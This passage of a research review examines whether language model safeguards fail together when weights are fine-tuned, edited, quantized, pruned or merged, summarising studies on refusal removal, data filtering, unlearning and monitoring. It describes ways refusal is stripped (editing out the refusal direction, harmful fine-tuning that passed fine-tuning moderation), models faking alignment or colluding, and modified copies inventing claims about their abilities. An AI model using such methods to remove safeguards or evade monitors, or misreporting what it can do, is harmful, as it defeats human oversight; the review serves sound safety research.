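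TAR also had side effects. The hardened biology model complied with some harmful requests that the original would have refused, so strengthening one safeguard seems to have weakened another in the same weights. It also became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Hossain and colleagues and Che and colleagues had similar trouble with TAR reducing general ability.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since made more modest claims for TAR. They claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the version Qi and colleagues examined, but only hundreds in a later version that cites Qi and colleagues' paper. They also acknowledge that resistance varies with the kind of fine-tuning.

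### Filtering at other scales

The 6.9-billion-weight models are still the largest in this group of public experiments. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have said they filter harmful content from pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The 2026 studies mostly use smaller models and substitute medical knowledge for weapons knowledge, because models this small have too little weapons knowledge to measure.

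Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This preserves more of the related science, since a harmless document may contain only a sentence or two of medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. It was also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

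*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It measures how much medical text an attacker needs to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. It also tests its own method, which trains on the filtered text but takes a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table gives the amount of medical text needed, in millions of tokens.

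| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model recovered after training on 100,000 tokens, which is a few dozen papers at most. That is about 0.0005% of its pre-training text, roughly a hundredth of the share that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. However, the two studies measured recovery differently. The 100,000-token test required the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had no extra training on them, and a model can improve at this by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues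 used WMDP questions, which require facts. A filtered model's resistance therefore depends a lot on what counts as recovery, and their 300 million tokens is not a general figure.

The figures for document filtering also didn't improve with size, whereas suppression during pre-training became more than five times as hard to undo. But even 2 million tokens is a small amount of text for a determined attacker. Starting the suppression later in pre-training made the knowledge harder to recover, so applying a safeguard late doesn't by itself make it fragile. RMU, applied after pre-training, added little at any size.

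*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit, though it is unknown how good the model would have been without the filter.

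A filtered model still needs refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, despite some worry that filtered models might not recognise the questions they should decline. Fine-tuning would presumably remove this refusal as easily as any other, and the model would then try to answer questions it knows little about. In Rathi and Radford's tests without refusal, the token-filtered model's answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. A wrong answer to a weapons question is safer than a correct one, but a wrong answer about a drug would serve a patient badly.

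## Whether one weakness explains the joint failures

The table compares ten kinds of change to a model's weights. "Lost" means that most of the models tested got clearly worse, "held" means that they barely changed, and "mixed" means that results differed between models or tests. "Untested" means that none of the studies behind the table measured that safeguard. The last column lists the safeguards that researchers measured in the same modified copies, since only those results can reveal a joint failure.

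| Change to the weights | Refusal | Truthfulness | Unlearning | Bias | Measured in the same copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful material | lost | mixed | lost | lost | refusal, truthfulness, bias |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | mixed | untested | lost | untested | none |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice | mixed | lost | untested | mixed | refusal with truthfulness; refusal with bias |
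| Reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers | lost | mixed | untested | mixed | refusal, truthfulness, bias |
| Editing out the refusal direction | lost | mixed | untested | mixed | refusal, truthfulness, bias |
| Rounding to 8 bits | held | held | held | held | refusal, truthfulness, bias |
| Rounding to 4 bits | mixed | held | lost | mixed | refusal, truthfulness, bias; truthfulness with unlearning |
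| Pruning | lost | mixed | mixed | mixed | refusal, truthfulness, bias |
| Averaging with the base model | untested | untested | untested | lost | none |
| Averaging several chat models | held | untested | untested | untested | none |

The last column never lists refusal and unlearning together, although that pair matters most for defence in depth. The bias column combines stereotype tests with ToxiGen, a hate-speech test. ToxiGen is the only evidence for the row on averaging with the base model.

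Safeguards could fail together because they are all small, late additions to a pretrained model, or because they depend on the same internal feature. The weight modification could also damage the model generally, or overturn whichever behaviours were most weakly established. None of these explanations fits every row.

### Three ways of removing refusal from the same models

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three of these changes on the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful requests with compliant answers, removed the refusal direction from a second, and trained a third by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge rewarding replies that broke a safety policy. All six copies scored near the top of the harmfulness scale. The table gives their scores on other tests in percent, where higher is better.

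| Model and change | TruthfulQA | BBQ | ToxiGen | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 62.9 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 68.9 | 83.8 |
| Refusal direction edited out | 60.2 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 75.9 | 82.9 | 66.8 | 83.7 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 45.9 | 44.7 | 58.7 | 24.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama, original | 55.0 | 64.1 | 84.9 | 60.3 | 76.9 |
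| Refusal direction edited out | 50.8 | 62.1 | 83.0 | 60.9 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 49.1 | 76.0 | 60.9 | 77.5 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 41.4 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 23.6 | 2.4 |

The fine-tuned copies did worse than the originals on all five tests, and the Llama copy could hardly do school mathematics any more. The edited copies lost little besides refusal, except that Qwen's ToxiGen score fell by 15 points. Reinforcement learning barely affected Qwen's other scores, but it lowered Llama's scores by 10 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on BBQ while leaving its mathematics and instruction following intact.

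Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat their training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also had to train the fine-tuned copies for longer to make them as compliant as the others, and the extra training caused some of the damage.

### A small change made late

Ji, Wang and colleagues give the most developed version of the late-change explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly, so it fits the largest datasets best. There is far more pre-training text than safety data, so any later disturbance to the model mostly worsens its fit to the safety data.

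Call the pre-training data $\mathcal{D}_1$, the safety data $\mathcal{D}_2$ and a small amount of new data $\mathcal{D}_3$. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the first two, and let $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$. Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is a million times larger than the safety data, adding new data worsens the fit to the safety data roughly a million times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness.

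They tested the idea by fine-tuning three Llama base models on ordinary instructions, TruthfulQA or safety data and saving copies at three stages. Training later copies on the answers of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, models that had received more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on unsafe data. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

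The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but someone who fine-tunes a finished model usually trains on the new data alone. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. In the 27 comparisons, the two directions use different target answers, so the loss could be lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text. And since each model trained on only one kind of data, the results show that truthfulness and safety training are each vulnerable to reversal, but not that they reverse together.

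*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to single training examples. The examples that most strongly return a model to its behavior before safety training are those whose answers differ most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted. This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning acts most strongly on the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal normally begins.

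If the late-change explanation is right, a modified model should drift back towards its base model and stop there, while anything settled during pre-training should survive. The other explanations don't predict this, and several results fit it. Rounding to 4 bits returned unlearned models to nearly their state before unlearning, averaging a chat model with its base model lowered its ToxiGen score to about the base model's, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text resisted fine-tuning far longer than unlearned models. It also explains why 4-bit rounding affects unlearning and refusal differently, since unlearning usually changes the weights much less than full safety training does.

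The safeguards' late addition explains the weight edit less well. The edit removes one late addition almost completely but leaves others mostly in place, so safeguards don't fail together just because they were added late. Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppressing knowledge late in pre-training made it harder to recover than suppressing it early, which suggests that timing matters less than the size of the change.

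The predicted stopping point would be easy to check, but neither Halloran nor Kabir and Tiganj tested the base models from before chat training. Their results therefore don't show whether truthfulness fell to the base model's level or below it. A fall well below that level would suggest general damage.

### A shared internal feature

If instead one direction in the activations, or one group of attention heads, supports refusal, truthful answers and fair treatment, removing it would weaken all three. Only this explanation predicts that restoring it would bring all three back.

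The edited copies directly test the first half of this explanation, and the results mostly do not support it. With refusal nearly gone, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 points in Qwen and 4 in Llama, while BBQ scores rose in one model and fell in the other. Qwen's 15-point fall on ToxiGen is the best evidence for a shared feature, but Llama lost only 2 points.

Kabir and Tiganj inserted the original model's refusal direction into the activations of the modified copies. This restored much of the refusal in the edited copies, some of it in the copies trained by reinforcement learning, and essentially none in the fine-tuned copies. The fine-tuned copies therefore didn't lose refusal just because they lost that direction. After the repair, the team measured only refusal. Running ToxiGen on the repaired Qwen copy could have shown whether its score recovered. They also caution that patching one direction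 doesn't prove that a safety representation has survived or disappeared.

Another of their experiments improved one kind of truthfulness with little effect on refusal. The copies trained by reinforcement learning claimed to have done things they couldn't do, and they invented facts about things that don't exist. On questions about nonexistent things, Llama gave a made-up answer 97% of the time, up from 16%, and Qwen 99%, up from 61%. The team then trained these copies a little further, rewarding them for admitting when they couldn't do what the user asked. The rate of made-up answers fell to 2% in Llama and 79% in Qwen. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed in Qwen (74.4% to 73.6%) and fell only from 80.7% to 75.6% in Llama. If a single feature controlled both behaviors, the extra training should have restored refusal as well.

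Compressed models also give the idea little support. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), pruning can change where in the model the refusal direction arises, but rounding doesn't. Kaya found that rounding error pushed activations along the refusal direction even in copies whose behaviour had not changed. The state of that direction is therefore a poor guide to whether a compressed model still refuses, let alone whether it is still truthful.

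It is harder to rule out a looser version of the explanation, in which safeguards share some components without all depending on a single one. Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of overlap when pushing a model towards truthfulness made it refuse less. The persona explanation of insecure-code fine-tuning also proposes a shared feature, and it allows honesty to fail while refusal survives. But a feature that can strengthen one safeguard while weakening another doesn't predict that they will fail together.

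### General damage

Refusing a request, avoiding a popular myth and ignoring a stereotype all require some ability, so a model that gets worse at everything will probably get worse at these too. If a general loss of ability explains the joint failures, safeguards should never fail in a model whose abilities are intact.

General damage to the model could well explain the joint failures after harmful fine-tuning on Llama. Its mathematics score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% and its coding score from 68.3% to zero, so the drops on TruthfulQA and BBQ are unsurprising. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found similar damage when they rounded the weights of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 4 bits. The share of harmful requests that it appeared to fulfil rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive replies also rose from 3% to 42%, and its coding score fell from 41% to 9%.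 Much of the apparent loss of refusal could be due to a judge misreading broken text.

Even in that badly damaged model, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 45.9% to 48.8%. The multiple-choice version doesn't require the model to write anything, so it can miss a collapse that is obvious in written answers.

General damage cannot explain the weight edit, which removed refusal without reducing ability. It also has trouble explaining the results for the Llama copy trained by reinforcement learning, which lost between 1 and 6 points on five tests of common sense and science but considerably more on TruthfulQA and BBQ. This is the clearest joint failure in the table that general damage can't easily explain, though it comes from a single copy.

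Loss of fluency is also a poor predictor among rounded models. Kaya rounded Qwen2.5-3B in several 4-bit formats. The format that most reduced the probability of the original model's own replies hardly changed how often the rounded model continued a harmful reply (-0.7 points). The default format did about half as much damage on that measure but raised the rate by 6.2 points.

General damage is therefore a good explanation for some of the lost truthfulness in fine-tuned and pruned models, but a poor one for lost refusal. If a study measures several safeguards but not general ability, its results can't distinguish general damage from the loss of specific safeguards.

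### Weakly held behaviours

Ferrara's margin model assumes that a disturbance reaches every behaviour and overturns those that the unmodified model preferred by only a small margin. It predicts that measuring the margins beforehand would show which safeguards will fail first. It also predicts that many individual answers will flip, some in each direction, with little effect on the total.

The evidence on rounding is good. Rath and Maliakkal summarise work by Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 models with rounded weights on 13 bias tests. Total scores moved by less than 2%, but up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers the model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. Rounding to 8 bits, the mildest disturbance in the table, left every safeguard intact.

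Agnihotri and colleagues tested several safeguards on the same rounded copies of Qwen3-4B, with about 300 prompts per test. At 4 bits, the model carried out 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7% before rounding, and 19.0% of harmful requests, up from 14.7%. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.0% on BBQ and barely changed on TruthfulQA (51.5% to 51.9%). With samples of this size, the rise in deception is probably real, but the other changes could all be due to chance. The deceptive requests were often morally ambiguous, and the original model already fulfilled 43% of them, so many of its decisions were presumably close. The margin model predicts the largest shift in such cases.

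Margins may also explain some differences between languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that rounding generally lowered fairness and safety scores, and that non-English results on a multilingual safety test, particularly in Korean, got worse under nearly every method. If developers give a model less safety training in those languages, its refusals there would have narrower margins, though the margins would need to be measured to find out.

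This explanation fits targeted changes poorly. On Ferrara's account, refusing an openly harmful request has one of the widest margins, yet the weight edit removes that refusal and leaves much weaker habits intact. An undirected disturbance also can't explain why models recovered long passages of novels they had unlearned after their weights were rounded.

### What alignment techniques have in common

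In a theoretical analysis from October 2025, Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe would be likely to fail under each of seven conditions. Two of the techniques, training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, are already standard. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations, such as its representation of honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a task among weaker AI systems and uses the result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

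| Condition | Techniques likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | debate |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
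| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Emergent misalignment | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Alignment training generalises badly | all except Scientist AI | |

The table follows Dung and Mai's summary, which doesn't always match their discussion. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as safe from both in the summary.

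The three cheapest techniques (the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to a common method, in which developers pre-train a model and then adjust its behaviour. This is close to the late-change explanation. They tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe is higher than if the techniques failed independently. But they also find enough variation between techniques to recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses.

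The analysis has limited relevance to changes to weights. Emergent misalignment is the only one of its seven conditions that involves modifying a finished model, and it doesn't cover rounding, pruning or merging. Each entry records only whether a technique might fail, so the entries can't be used to calculate the correlation $r$ between two failures. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to a condition and still fail at different times.

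Experiments also cast some doubt on one of Dung and Mai's more hopeful judgments, that representation engineering could probably guard against emergent misalignment. They give circuit-breaking as an example of the technique, but O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit-breaking failed early under fine-tuning on hazardous biology. That is a different threat, but a safeguard that fine-tuning removes easily may not survive the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment either. Dung and Mai say their selection is not exhaustive and that future evidence should revise it.

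### Safeguards outside the weights

Dung and Mai left monitoring out to keep their analysis focused, but they consider it promising because it differs so much from the techniques they compared. A developer that keeps its weights private can check requests and replies with separate models, limit who has access and cut off a customer. Rounding the main model's weights or fine-tuning it for a customer doesn't alter a separate filter. On this view, joint failures of safeguards built into the weights matter much less than the table suggests.

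If two safeguards in the weights fail together with probability 0.055, adding a filter that fails independently 10% of the time lowers the probability that all three fail to 0.0055. The filter is valuable mainly because its failures have a different cause.

Halloran notes that the weight edit currently requires direct access to the weights, so a customer who can only upload training data can't perform it. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't require that access. Halloran cites earlier work in which a dataset with a small share of harmful examples passed OpenAI's moderation of fine-tuning data and reduced GPT-4o's refusals by as much as 95.8% on standard tests. A filter on the fine-tuned model's replies could still have caught some of the harm.

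Some safeguards outside a model still depend on its weights. A company might use a copy of the same model to judge whether requests are harmful. When Kabir and Tiganj tested their modified copies on such judgments, the fine-tuned copies did much worse than the originals, while the copies trained by reinforcement learning did about as well. A company would be safer using an unmodified model as the judge. Changing the weights can also make monitors that read a model's activations less reliable. The classifier that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained missed more harmful replies after harmful fine-tuning than after benign fine-tuning.

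An operator can also add an instruction to reflect on safety before answering. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, this lowered the score of the Qwen copy trained by reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, but the fine-tuned Qwen copy fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. The fine-tuned Llama copy fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the Llama copy trained by reinforcement learning (5.0 to 2.7), so Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that fine-tuned models barely respond to reflection does not fit Llama. The instruction's effect therefore depends on both the model and how it lost its refusals.

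When a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or access limits. In the example above, the probability that nothing stops a harmful reply returns to 0.055, and someone who deliberately removes the safeguards can push it close to 1. Ji and colleagues describe release as a trade-off because it lets outside researchers find and fix weaknesses quickly but also makes misuse easier. They expect defeating safety training to become much easier if methods for reversing it improve. A firm that builds a product on released weights can install its own filter, and has more reason to if it has rounded or fine-tuned the model, but nobody can make every user install one.
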